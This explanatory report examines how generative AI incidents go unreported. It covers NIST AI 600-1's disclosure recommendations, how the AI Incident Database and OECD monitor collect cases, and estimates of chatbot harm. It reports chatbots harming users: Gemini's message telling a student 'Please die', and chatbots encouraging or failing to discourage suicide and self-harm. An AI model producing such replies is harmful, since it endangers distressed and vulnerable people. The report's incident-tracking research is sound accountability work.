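# Underreporting of generative AI incidents and the disclosure recommendations of NIST AI 600-1

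## What does NIST AI 600-1 say about incidents, and what does it recommend?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes to harm, such as a chatbot reply that pushes a distressed user towards self-harm or a fake intimate image of a real person. No one has a full count of these incidents. Researchers and governments know mainly about those that somebody reported or a journalist covered, and underreporting is the gap between these and all the incidents that happen. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video. One of its four main themes is incident disclosure, which means telling people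 outside an organisation that an incident happened.

### Origin and status of the profile

The guide builds on NIST's more general *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), or AI RMF, a voluntary framework for organisations of any size and sector. The AI RMF organises AI risk management under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each divided into categories and subcategories. The guide is a profile, which means it applies the framework to a particular setting or technology, in this case generative AI. Both documents address "AI actors", the people and organisations with an active part in an AI system's life, such as its developer or the business that deploys it.

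President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to have NIST write the profile. NIST released the final version on 26 July 2024, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the July 2024 text in 2026, with no later edition.

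However, the framework on which the profile is based is being revised. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The profile also covers misinformation, under one of its twelve risks, and its recommendations are numbered after the framework's subcategories, so a new framework would probably require a new profile.

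NIST drew the profile's content largely from its Generative AI Public Working Group, an open consultation. The group considered only governance, pre-deployment testing, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from and how it has changed) and incident disclosure. NIST also limited the profile to risks with some empirical evidence.

Under subcategory Map 5.1 of NIST AI 600-1, organisations estimate how likely and how large each impact of a system is, using public incident reports among other sources. If most incidents are never reported publicly, an organisation that follows Map 5.1 faithfully may still underestimate how likely an impact is.

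### The appendix on incident disclosure

NIST sets out its view of incidents in Appendix A.1.8, which runs to little more than a page. It opens with a definition that follows, almost word for word, one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, had published two months earlier. According to Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of four kinds:

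- harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

NIST keeps the OECD's four kinds of harm and makes two changes. It replaces "leads to" with "contributes to", and it adds in brackets that harm to health includes psychological harm and harm to mental health. Elham Tabassi of NIST worked on both the profile and the OECD text, the latter as co-chair of the OECD's expert group on incidents.

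The change of verb is probably the more important of the two. Suppose a man with a long history of depression takes his own life after months of conversation with a chatbot. It may be impossible to establish that the chatbot led to his death, because he had other reasons for despair. The claim that it contributed is weaker and so easier to support. The OECD's "indirectly" narrows the difference, so the two definitions will agree on most cases, but NIST's includes more of the borderline ones, and many chatbot cases are borderline.

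The bracket changes less than it seems to, because Perset and Aranda also count psychological harm as harm to health, in a note below the definition. The note is easy to miss because *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the web page about the OECD's news-based incident tracker, reprints the definition without it.

NIST did not include the other notes. In them, Perset and Aranda specify that "use" includes deliberate misuse and use outside a system's intended purpose, that training a model on proprietary material can be an incident even before the model is deployed, and that hate speech and disinformation fall under violations of rights. All three points are relevant to generative AI. NIST's wording does not rule them out, but a company that has only the profile must infer them.

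The OECD paper also grades incidents by severity, but NIST did not adopt the grades. A "serious AI incident" involves, for instance, a death or serious harm to health, and an "AI disaster" disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The paper also defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards. NIST's appendix has no term for a hazard. It does add a distinction between incidents that happen to a single person and incidents that exist only in the aggregate, such as systemic discrimination.

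NIST writes that "formal channels do not currently exist to report and document AI incidents." Several public databases have emerged in their place, including the AI Incident Database, a human-edited collection of reported AI harms, and the OECD's monitor. NIST observes that the people who run these databases decide case by case what kinds of incident to track, and that some base the decision on the amount of media coverage.

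The sentence about formal channels is too strong if read literally, because the profile itself contains counterexamples. One of its recommendations refers to breach reports under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and to the crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires for autonomous vehicles. Those are formal channels, and an injury caused by a self-driving car's error is an AI incident under NIST's definition. The claim is much more accurate for generative AI, since NIST doesn't name a body responsible for receiving reports that a chatbot has harmed its user.

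In the appendix, NIST does not estimate how many incidents go unreported or say which kinds the databases miss. It identifies a missing institution and infers that better reporting would help because AI actors could trace harms to their source. That inference is reasonable, but estimating the size of the gap requires other evidence.

The rest of the appendix is about documentation. NIST recommends that organisations log, record and analyse incidents, share information regularly, and keep change management records, version history and metadata. The last three help with investigations because a chatbot's reply depends on the underlying model, the instructions the operator places before the user's text, safety filters, and any documents or tools the system consults. A company can change any of these without its users noticing. Someone investigating a harmful reply a month later may be testing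 a different system from the one that produced it, and may wrongly conclude that the fault was a fluke. A version history shows what was running on the day, and metadata such as the time of the exchange links the reply to that version.

NIST AI 600-1 specifically mentions third-party inputs and plugins. A plugin lets a language model read outside data or operate other software, so the content that triggers a harmful output can come from a source that neither the developer nor the user controls. NIST notes that this content is often distributed "with inconsistent or insufficient access control". A developer's log of the final output would not be enough to find the cause.

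NIST is vaguer about who should report. It says that AI actors "should be aware of their roles" in reporting incidents, the only "should" in the appendix's text on incidents. It does not define those roles, but suggests that organisations "could consider" writing guidelines that do. A single chatbot may involve one company that trained the model, another that built a product on it and a third that offers the product to customers, and each can assume that another will make the report. More than two years later, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin in which SI stands for super intelligence, still lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

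### The suggested actions

Most of the profile consists of tables of suggested actions. Each action has a code and one or more tags for the risks it addresses. GV-4.3-002, for example, is the second action under subcategory 4.3 of the govern function. NIST lets organisations decide which actions apply to them. The actions on incidents are spread across the tables.

Two of the suggested actions concern record-keeping. GV-4.3-002 recommends that organisations set minimum criteria for incident reports, and NIST offers nine fields as examples. Because these are only examples, two companies could both follow the action and still have forms that do not match, which does little for the standardisation NIST hopes for in the appendix. MG-4.3-002 is broader and recommends that organisations have procedures to record and track errors, near misses and negative impacts.

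The risk tags on these two actions are odd. NIST links GV-4.3-002 only to information security, and MG-4.3-002 to information integrity and confabulation, its term for false output presented with confidence. A company preparing for cases of self-harm might search the tables for the risk of dangerous or violent content, and it would find neither action.

NIST AI 600-1 recommends that organisations assign roles and write procedures for telling AI actors and downstream stakeholders, including people who may be affected, about incidents through "community or official resources" (GV-2.1-001). It names five: the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). GV-1.6-003 lists the same five as places to check for known issues when an organisation inventories its AI systems.

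Of the five databases, the AI Incident Database is the closest fit for reports of harm. CVE and NVD catalogue software security flaws and have no obvious place for a report that a chatbot frightened someone. The OECD's monitor draws on news articles, and the OECD says an open submission process is still in development. Underreporting also affects buyers, because GV-6.1-009 includes checking vendors against incident or vulnerability databases, and those checks will miss incidents that nobody reported.

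Another group of actions covers suppliers. In GV-6.2-002, NIST recommends documenting incidents that involve third-party data and systems, including open-source software. GV-6.2-003 adds a response plan for such incidents, with a named owner and regular rehearsals. Under GV-6.2-007, contracts should clearly assign responsibility for incidents, and NIST suggests that buyers ask their vendors to notify them of "serious incidents", though the parties would have to define "serious" themselves. This may be the most useful of the disclosure actions, because a contract can bind a vendor where the profile cannot.

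NIST gives more space to what happens after an incident. GV-1.5-002 and MG-4.3-001 cover after-action reviews, in which an organisation checks whether its response and disclosures followed procedure and where the procedure fell short. MG-4.2-002 adds post-mortem analysis with the relevant AI actors to find root causes. These reviews depend on the logs and version histories described in the appendix, because finding the root cause of an output requires knowing which system produced it.

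Employees may know of incidents that their employer has not disclosed. In GV-2.1-005, NIST recommends protections for whistleblowers who reasonably believe that the organisation is breaking the law, has already caused harm, or poses a risk to public safety that is "specific and empirically well-substantiated". Someone who has seen a worrying pattern in chat logs, but has no study to prove it, might not qualify.

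The last action, MG-4.3-003, is to report incidents as existing law requires. Its examples are HIPAA and the NHTSA's crash reports. It creates no new legal duty for organisations.

### The nine fields applied to one case

A well-documented case shows how much the minimum record would capture. On 13 November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of older adults. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) reports that the exchange had been about income after retirement and that the threatening message followed a request to verify a fact. The message addressed Reddy as "human", called him a burden on society and ended with "Please die. Please."

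CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes his sister Sumedha, who was sitting next to him, as saying they were both "thoroughly freaked out". She posted the exchange on Reddit, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. Google told CBS that language models can sometimes give "non-sensical responses", and Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reported that the company acknowledged on X that the message broke its policies. The case is now listed in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 845*.

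| Field in GV-4.3-002 | Entry for the Gemini case |
|---|---|
| System ID | 845, if the field means a record number. NIST's remark that it is probably auto-generated suggests so. |
| Title | Gemini allegedly generates a threatening response to a routine query |
| Reporter | Sumedha Reddy on Reddit, then CBS News |
| System/Source | Gemini, Google's chatbot |
| Data Reported | The conversation, through a shared link, and a screenshot. If NIST meant "date reported", a day between 13 and 18 November 2024. |
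| Date of Incident | 13 November 2024 |
| Description | During a homework session about ageing, the chatbot produced an abusive message telling the user to die. |
| Impact(s) | Distress to the student and his sister |
| Stakeholder(s) Impacted | Vidhay Reddy and, in the AI Incident Database's record, Gemini users generally |

The fifth field is probably a misprint, because "Date of Incident" follows it. Otherwise the form works reasonably well, since someone unfamiliar with the incident could learn from it what happened, when, and to whom.

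The record has no field for severity. An evening's fright may or may not amount to harm to mental health, but the same words could have done far worse to a reader who was already suicidal. Records without severity grades would not distinguish the two events. The record also has no field for the cause. Google's remark about non-sensical responses describes a general weakness of language models and does not explain why this conversation went wrong when so many others do not.

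The AI Incident Database record names Google and Gemini but also leaves out the model version, so a reader cannot tell whether a later Gemini model has the same fault. NIST recommends, in the appendix, keeping version history.

There is also no field for earlier similar events. Tom's Guide linked the case to one a few weeks earlier in which a chatbot had allegedly pushed a teenager to suicide. Without a field for such links, people have to remember them or software has to infer them. For Incident 845, the AI Incident Database's automatic text matching suggests a sensible match, Microsoft's 2016 Tay chatbot, but also two poor ones, both accidents with security robots.

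Other templates are more detailed. The EU's draft *Reporting Template* (2025) has fields for the software version, the likely cause, the number of users affected and the remedial action. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the severity of harm, technical data and the surrounding circumstances in its proposed components for a mandatory regime.

NIST's shorter list may make it easier for the public to report incidents. Sumedha Reddy could not have known the model version or the cause, and a form that required them might have discouraged her from reporting. Google could have supplied both. A short form for the public and a longer one for developers would solve this problem, but NIST does not separate the two.

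### Recipients, deadlines and near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and describes seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. They include who sends and who receives reports, whether anyone enforces reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and whether harm must already have happened.

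The profile is voluntary throughout, apart from the reminder to obey existing law. It designates no recipient for reports, and the five public resources are suggestions. It sets no deadline either. The closest provision is MG-2.4-003, under which an organisation gives stakeholders a timeline of its own choosing for fixing a problem. "Reporter" is one of the nine fields, but the profile gives no guidance on when to withhold the reporter's name.

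The profile contains very little incident reporting as NIST later defined the term. The slides for NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a May workshop, distinguish incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority, from information sharing, an ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Nearly everything in the profile about telling outsiders is information sharing. The exceptions are MG-4.3-003 and a phrase in MG-4.3-001 about legal and regulatory bodies, and both depend on rules made elsewhere. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) does include a step for notifying government, though it too is voluntary and mainly concerns organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents.

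Users of NIST's guidance seem to have noticed how thin it is. A March 2026 report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review, recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as incident monitoring (NIST, 2026).

NIST's definition of an incident, given in the appendix, requires harm, so it excludes near misses. In the tables of actions, MG-4.3-002 still has organisations record near misses. But the actions on telling other people, especially GV-2.1-001, apply to incidents, and GV-4.3-003, on sharing information between organisations, applies to "any negative impact". A company could therefore follow all of these actions and keep a careful log of near misses without ever showing it to anyone. If Google had judged that Vidhay Reddy was startled but unharmed, the message telling him to die could have stayed in such a log, and the public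 would have known of it only because his sister posted it.

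## How do the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor collect incidents?

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents both start mainly from news stories. At the AI Incident Database (AIID), people submit articles and a human editor decides what to do with them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automatic. The same event can be one record in the AIID and several in the monitor, so using the totals requires knowing how each collection works.

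### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began the work that became the AIID in late 2018. Aviation and nuclear power systematically record their failures. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that AI companies were repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built anything similar for AI. McGregor first worked with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and later co-founded the Responsible AI Collaborative to run the database. The founders expected companies and governments to collect and share incidents too, but McGregor says this has not happened as they hoped.

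The AIID defines an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. This is broader than the NIST and OECD definitions, which require actual harm and so exclude near misses. Because the harm only has to be alleged, editors can record the claims in a lawsuit without deciding whether they are true, which is why many titles contain "allegedly" or "reportedly".

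Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which encourages people to submit events even when they are unsure whether they qualify. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026 in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Of these, 934 were anonymous and the rest came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some use keyword alerts or search foreign-language news with translation software. Most submissions are news articles, but people also send court filings, academic papers and social media posts.

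An editor then decides whether the article describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. According to one headline, 54 workers needed treatment, and according to another, 24 went to hospital. The AIID treats these as two reports of one incident. The paper's dataset had 3,805 reports for 815 incidents, or between four and five per incident.

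The AIID also classifies an event as a "variant" if it shares the causes, harms and type of system of an incident already on record. It classifies harms that have not yet happened, or that nobody has yet detected, as "issues" and does not count them as incidents.

Even without variants, a single incident can involve a great deal of harm and still add only one to the total. In Incident 1585, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. In Incident 1566, which counts the same, one resident of Indore, India, reportedly lost about $2,000 to a caller with an AI-generated voice.

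The total also depends heavily on the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, who has contributed 3,336 reports, more than half of all submissions. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how one search affected the data. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. Of the 148 incidents the AIID added between May and July 2026, 15 concern Kosovo, by a count of the titles. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, but the search did preserve events that had received little or no attention from media outside Kosovo.

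Once an incident is in the database, researchers can label it under several classification schemes. The harm taxonomy from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, records what kind of harm occurred and to whom. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme records what the system was for, what technology it used and why it failed. The AIID hosts more than one scheme because its founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Researchers therefore can't simply look up what share of incidents involved physical injury.

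MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies the AIID's records by cause and by seven domains of risk, with 24 subdomains. The researchers also use an AI tool to sort incidents by type of harm and severity, but they had not fully validated the tool when TIME reported on their work. Since the tracker reuses AIID records, its numbers are not independent evidence that incidents are rising.

### The OECD monitor

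The OECD's monitor entered its first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page. Since November 2024 it has relied on large language models. The OECD describes a daily process with roughly these steps:

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters, which it calls events. The monitor retrieves the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
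2. A small language model filters out events that seem irrelevant, using only a summary of each. A larger model then labels the remaining events as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models repeat the exercise on the full text of each article. If the articles disagree, the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, type of harm and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by the outlets' national rankings.
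5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

This description includes no human check of individual entries, and the OECD says it does not independently verify the articles. However, the monitor covers news in many languages, and far more of it than two or three editors could read.

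One consequence is duplication. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably become separate events. Coverage of AI harms often lasts much longer. A newspaper may report a death in March, a lawsuit in August and a settlement the following year. The fifth step should catch some of these duplicates, but a summary of a court filing may not closely resemble a summary of the death.

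The fifth step can also fail for entries with the same date. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two entries dated 4 December about Bitcoin falling below $50,000 because investors feared that AI would break its cryptography. Both were listed as hazards in the same country and told nearly the same story.

The monitor also contains composite entries, which combine many cases. Event Registry groups articles by news story, and an article about a trend counts as one story. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is a single entry for a year of deepfakes used for misinformation, harassment and fraud. Another entry covers AI-enabled fraud throughout Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. A third combines a Samsung robot, proposed Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots, and a Chinese arms company's military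 robots.

The labels are sometimes doubtful too. In one entry from December 2026, a scammer used AI-generated pictures to ask an 81-year-old man in Taiwan for money, and bank staff and police stopped the payment. The model classified this as an incident, although its output described the harm as "narrowly averted" and the OECD defines a near miss as a hazard. Many of the entries labelled as hazards are warnings from prominent people, such as Bill Gates's warning to the US Congress about jobs and cyberattacks.

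Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories. The AIID had 12 matches for the same year: six individual cases, three safety tests and three composites. Human editing therefore does not remove composites entirely. The search covered one topic in one country, and the ratio of entries to distinct cases could be quite different for, say, robotaxi crashes.

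A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also accepts public submissions. Its definition covers events that cause or potentially cause harm, but only if the event "becomes public". *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes a way to assess risk from the severity of harms and uses AIAAIC's data. It notes that the OECD monitor identifies who was affected mainly through automated extraction from news articles.

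### What the counts mean

The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. The yearly figure was under 100 before 2022. According to the same report, the OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326.

Both collections have grown since. The AIID's numbering reached 1,618 with the batch for May to July 2026. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor in mid-2026, and by early December the monitor's website listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined. Some of that increase may come from older entries, because the OECD has been relabelling those from before November 2024 with its current method.

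The two series shouldn't be added together or compared directly. They draw on many of the same articles, so the sum would count a widely reported event at least twice. They also count different things. In the AIID, an editor decides which reports belong to the same incident, while an entry in the monitor is a cluster of articles that a model found relevant. The AIID includes near misses among its incidents, and the monitor is supposed to class them as hazards. The monitor's count of 435 in a month and the AIID's 362 in a year therefore don't show that the AIID misses more than nine-tenths of incidents.

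The AIID also keeps updating its counts for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). About 40 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 are dated 2025, so a new count for that year would probably be well above 362.

Comparing a series with its own past is safer but can still mislead. At the AAAI conference in January 2026, the OECD's team reported that the number of incidents in the monitor was rising but that their share of all AI-related news events was stable (OECD, 2026, abstract). The share has now fallen, according to the monitor's website. That could mean AI is causing less harm relative to its use, or that journalists are writing more about AI companies' products and stock prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sensibly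 presents its results as patterns in media coverage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that, to estimate risk, researchers would also need to know how widely people use the systems and what fraction of incidents is reported.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

Some of these problems arise because news articles were never meant to be incident reports. In February 2025 the OECD published a form designed for the purpose. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 criteria from four existing schemes, including the AIID and the monitor. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 that supplied something important, for a total of 29. Seven are mandatory:

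- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system is related to it, for example as a direct cause or a contributing factor;
- who is submitting the report, and their connection to the incident;
- supporting material;
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster;
- the type of harm.

The main additions to NIST's nine example fields are severity and the link between the system and the harm. The optional criteria add further details, such as the system's version, the number of people affected, steps to reproduce the incident and any action taken in response.

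Having both mandatory and optional fields suits cases like that of Vidhay Reddy, a student who received a Gemini response telling him to die. His sister could have completed all seven mandatory fields, with a screenshot as supporting material, and Google could have used the optional fields to add the model version and what it did to fix the fault.

Oddly, however, the date of the incident and the name of the AI system are both optional. A valid report that a chatbot encouraged self-harm could omit the chatbot's name and the date. This makes reporting easier for a witness who doesn't know these details, but it also makes it hard to tell whether two reports are about the same event, and duplicates are already a problem for the monitor. Anyone who builds a reporting system on the framework could address this by making more of the criteria mandatory, which Perset and colleagues allow.

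The framework is only a data format, so someone still has to collect the reports. Perset and colleagues planned to test it by opening the monitor to public submissions, a step still in development. The framework may have had more effect on standards. McGregor writes that it "kicked off" work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). McGregor contributed to the framework, so he is not a neutral judge of its influence. His post does not include the names of the standards or details of their progress.

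For now, an event enters the OECD monitor only if a news outlet covers it. The AIID also accepts reports directly from victims and witnesses, but someone still has to write them. If a user complains about a chatbot only to the company that runs it, and the company tells no one else, neither collection will include the complaint, however serious the harm.

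## How many incidents go unreported, and why?

Nobody knows what share of generative AI incidents goes unreported. To calculate it, researchers would need an estimate of all incidents, in the same units as the records, and they lack one for most kinds of harm. They do have a rough estimate of the scale of one harm, two studies of what companies tell their investors, and considerable evidence about why incidents go unreported.

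### What a count measures

A raw count of incidents mixes three things, as Mengesha and colleagues point out: how much opportunity for harm there is (exposure), how often harm follows from it, and how readily people notice and report the harm. Roughly:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

If the number of recorded chatbot harms doubles in a year, chatbots may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may be using chatbots that are no worse than before, or newspapers may just have become more interested. The count fits all three explanations, so a rise is not evidence of worse systems or of better reporting.

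Abraham and colleagues try to separate the factors with a statistical model. For self-driving cars, they measure exposure by the autonomous miles that companies report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They also allow for the delay between an event and its report, and use Google search trends to identify surges in public attention. Nobody records a similar measure of exposure for deepfakes, so they use the number of GitHub users who have starred the main open-source deepfake projects. This is a much weaker measure because people who use a commercial face-swapping app may never visit GitHub.

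### An estimate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues apply their method to conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that there were about 4 million of these conversations in 2025, and ask in how many a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matches for that year in the AIID and 77 in the OECD monitor, which together contained fewer than ten distinct individual cases.

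They reach this figure in three steps:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. The researchers assume that 18% were in the US, and scale the result up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gives about 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
2. **Conversations about suicide.** OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, that is about 51,000 people a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. Over each full year, it comes to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
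3. **Undesired replies.** From OpenAI's test results, the researchers assume that 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying month by month gives 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The share of undesired replies is the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI chose test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", but the estimate applies them to ordinary traffic. OpenAI's standard is also stricter than the researchers' question, because a reply could discourage suicide and still fall short of the company's guidelines in some other way. Both problems make the estimate too high, perhaps by a lot. If the true shares were a tenth of those in the tests, the 2025 total would be about 400,000.

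Other assumptions could make the number too high or too low. The 0.15% figure counts people, so someone who has several such conversations in a week counts once, but a conversation that continues into a second week may count twice. It leaves out users who only hint at suicidal thoughts and includes some false alarms. It comes from one company in October 2025, but the researchers apply it to every chatbot for two years. Google had published no equivalent figure for Gemini by May 2026. Companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, could be considerably worse than ChatGPT.

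Even 400,000 is vastly more than a dozen records, but the ratio between them isn't an underreporting rate, because the two numbers count different things. The individual cases in the databases are mostly people who died or harmed themselves, whereas the estimate counts conversations with a bad reply, many of which may have led to no further harm. Calculating the rate would require something like the number of people who harmed themselves after such a conversation, which nobody knows.

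The change between the two years is more informative than either total. Estimated harm rose about 1.7-fold and exposure about threefold, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.57 (1.7/3) of its earlier level. (The paper misprints the fraction as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.) Over the same period, matching records rose from 2 to 12 in the AIID and from 8 to 77 in the OECD monitor. Each conversation may have been getting safer while total harm grew, but someone who looked only at the records would probably have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

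However, the evidence for this improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies, so dividing harm by exposure gives back the average share, which was 60% in 2024 and about 33% in 2025. Errors in the test scores therefore affect the result, while errors in the number of users largely cancel out. There is some support from real use, since OpenAI estimates that its new safeguards and updated model cut the rate of non-compliant replies about self-harm by 65%. Mengesha and colleagues are cautious, and their model gives a 59% weight to exposure having risen while harm per conversation fell, 10% to both having risen, and 32% to the trend being unclassifiable.

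### What companies tell their investors

Companies often know more about their systems' failures than journalists do, so their disclosures are an obvious place to look for unreported incidents. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important, in their filings. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 incidents from three public databases to these filings. For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

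For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before or after the incident. Filings included the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false output or security flaws, but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and damage to the news media. One incident whose risk type went undisclosed was a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The researchers say coverage differs because companies disclose harms that could cost them money, and harms to society at large rarely give any one person grounds to sue.

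Companies did not necessarily disclose the incidents in the covered half. Gemini's threatening message to Vidhay Reddy counts as covered because Alphabet's filings mentioned that type of risk, but an investor could read such a general warning without learning that anything had happened to Reddy. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

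In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 AIID incidents involving 21 listed companies and searched each company's main filings from the following 12 months for reports of them. Only four incidents were identifiable in the filings. For another three, the filings mentioned a related legal consequence, and for 278 they contained only generic language about a similar technology or harm. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors appeared in any specific form.

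The few disclosed incidents tended to be expensive or to involve legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read in full every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no missed disclosures.

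General warnings about AI are becoming more common. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies had become more likely to disclose actual incidents.

These studies are limited as evidence of underreporting because their samples came from databases that rely mainly on the media, so every incident was already public. They show how rarely companies report known incidents to investors, but provide no direct evidence about incidents that companies kept to themselves. They also leave out unlisted companies. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company, and OpenAI, which was outside the sample, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Matching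 by risk type is also lenient, so the true coverage is probably below one half.

A company that leaves an incident out of a filing does not necessarily break the law. The SEC's rules exist to protect investors, and an incident that frightens a student has no visible effect on Alphabet's profits. Neither study claims that any company breached a duty.

### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters an incident must pass before it enters a public database: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise the AI's part in it, a record must survive, the record must reach someone willing to report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. The losses compound, so if 70% of incidents passed each filter (an invented figure), only about 12% would reach the database.

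Incidents are harder to detect in generative AI than in most software. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. For Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. Many of the generative AI monitors were adapted from tools for other services, which can easily measure whether a server responds but not whether its answer makes sense. These monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8% for the other services.

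The 38.3% figure covers only incidents that somebody reported, so it doesn't measure the share that Microsoft missed. Most of these incidents were slow or failed services rather than harms to people. Still, the figure suggests that companies depend heavily on users to notice bad output, and a user who is in distress or believes a false answer may be unable to complain.

Responsibility is also often split between organisations, such as a model's developer, a cloud provider and the company that runs the final product. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. For example, the developer might see a strange request without knowing what the product did with the answer, while the company running the product might receive a complaint but have no access to the model's logs.

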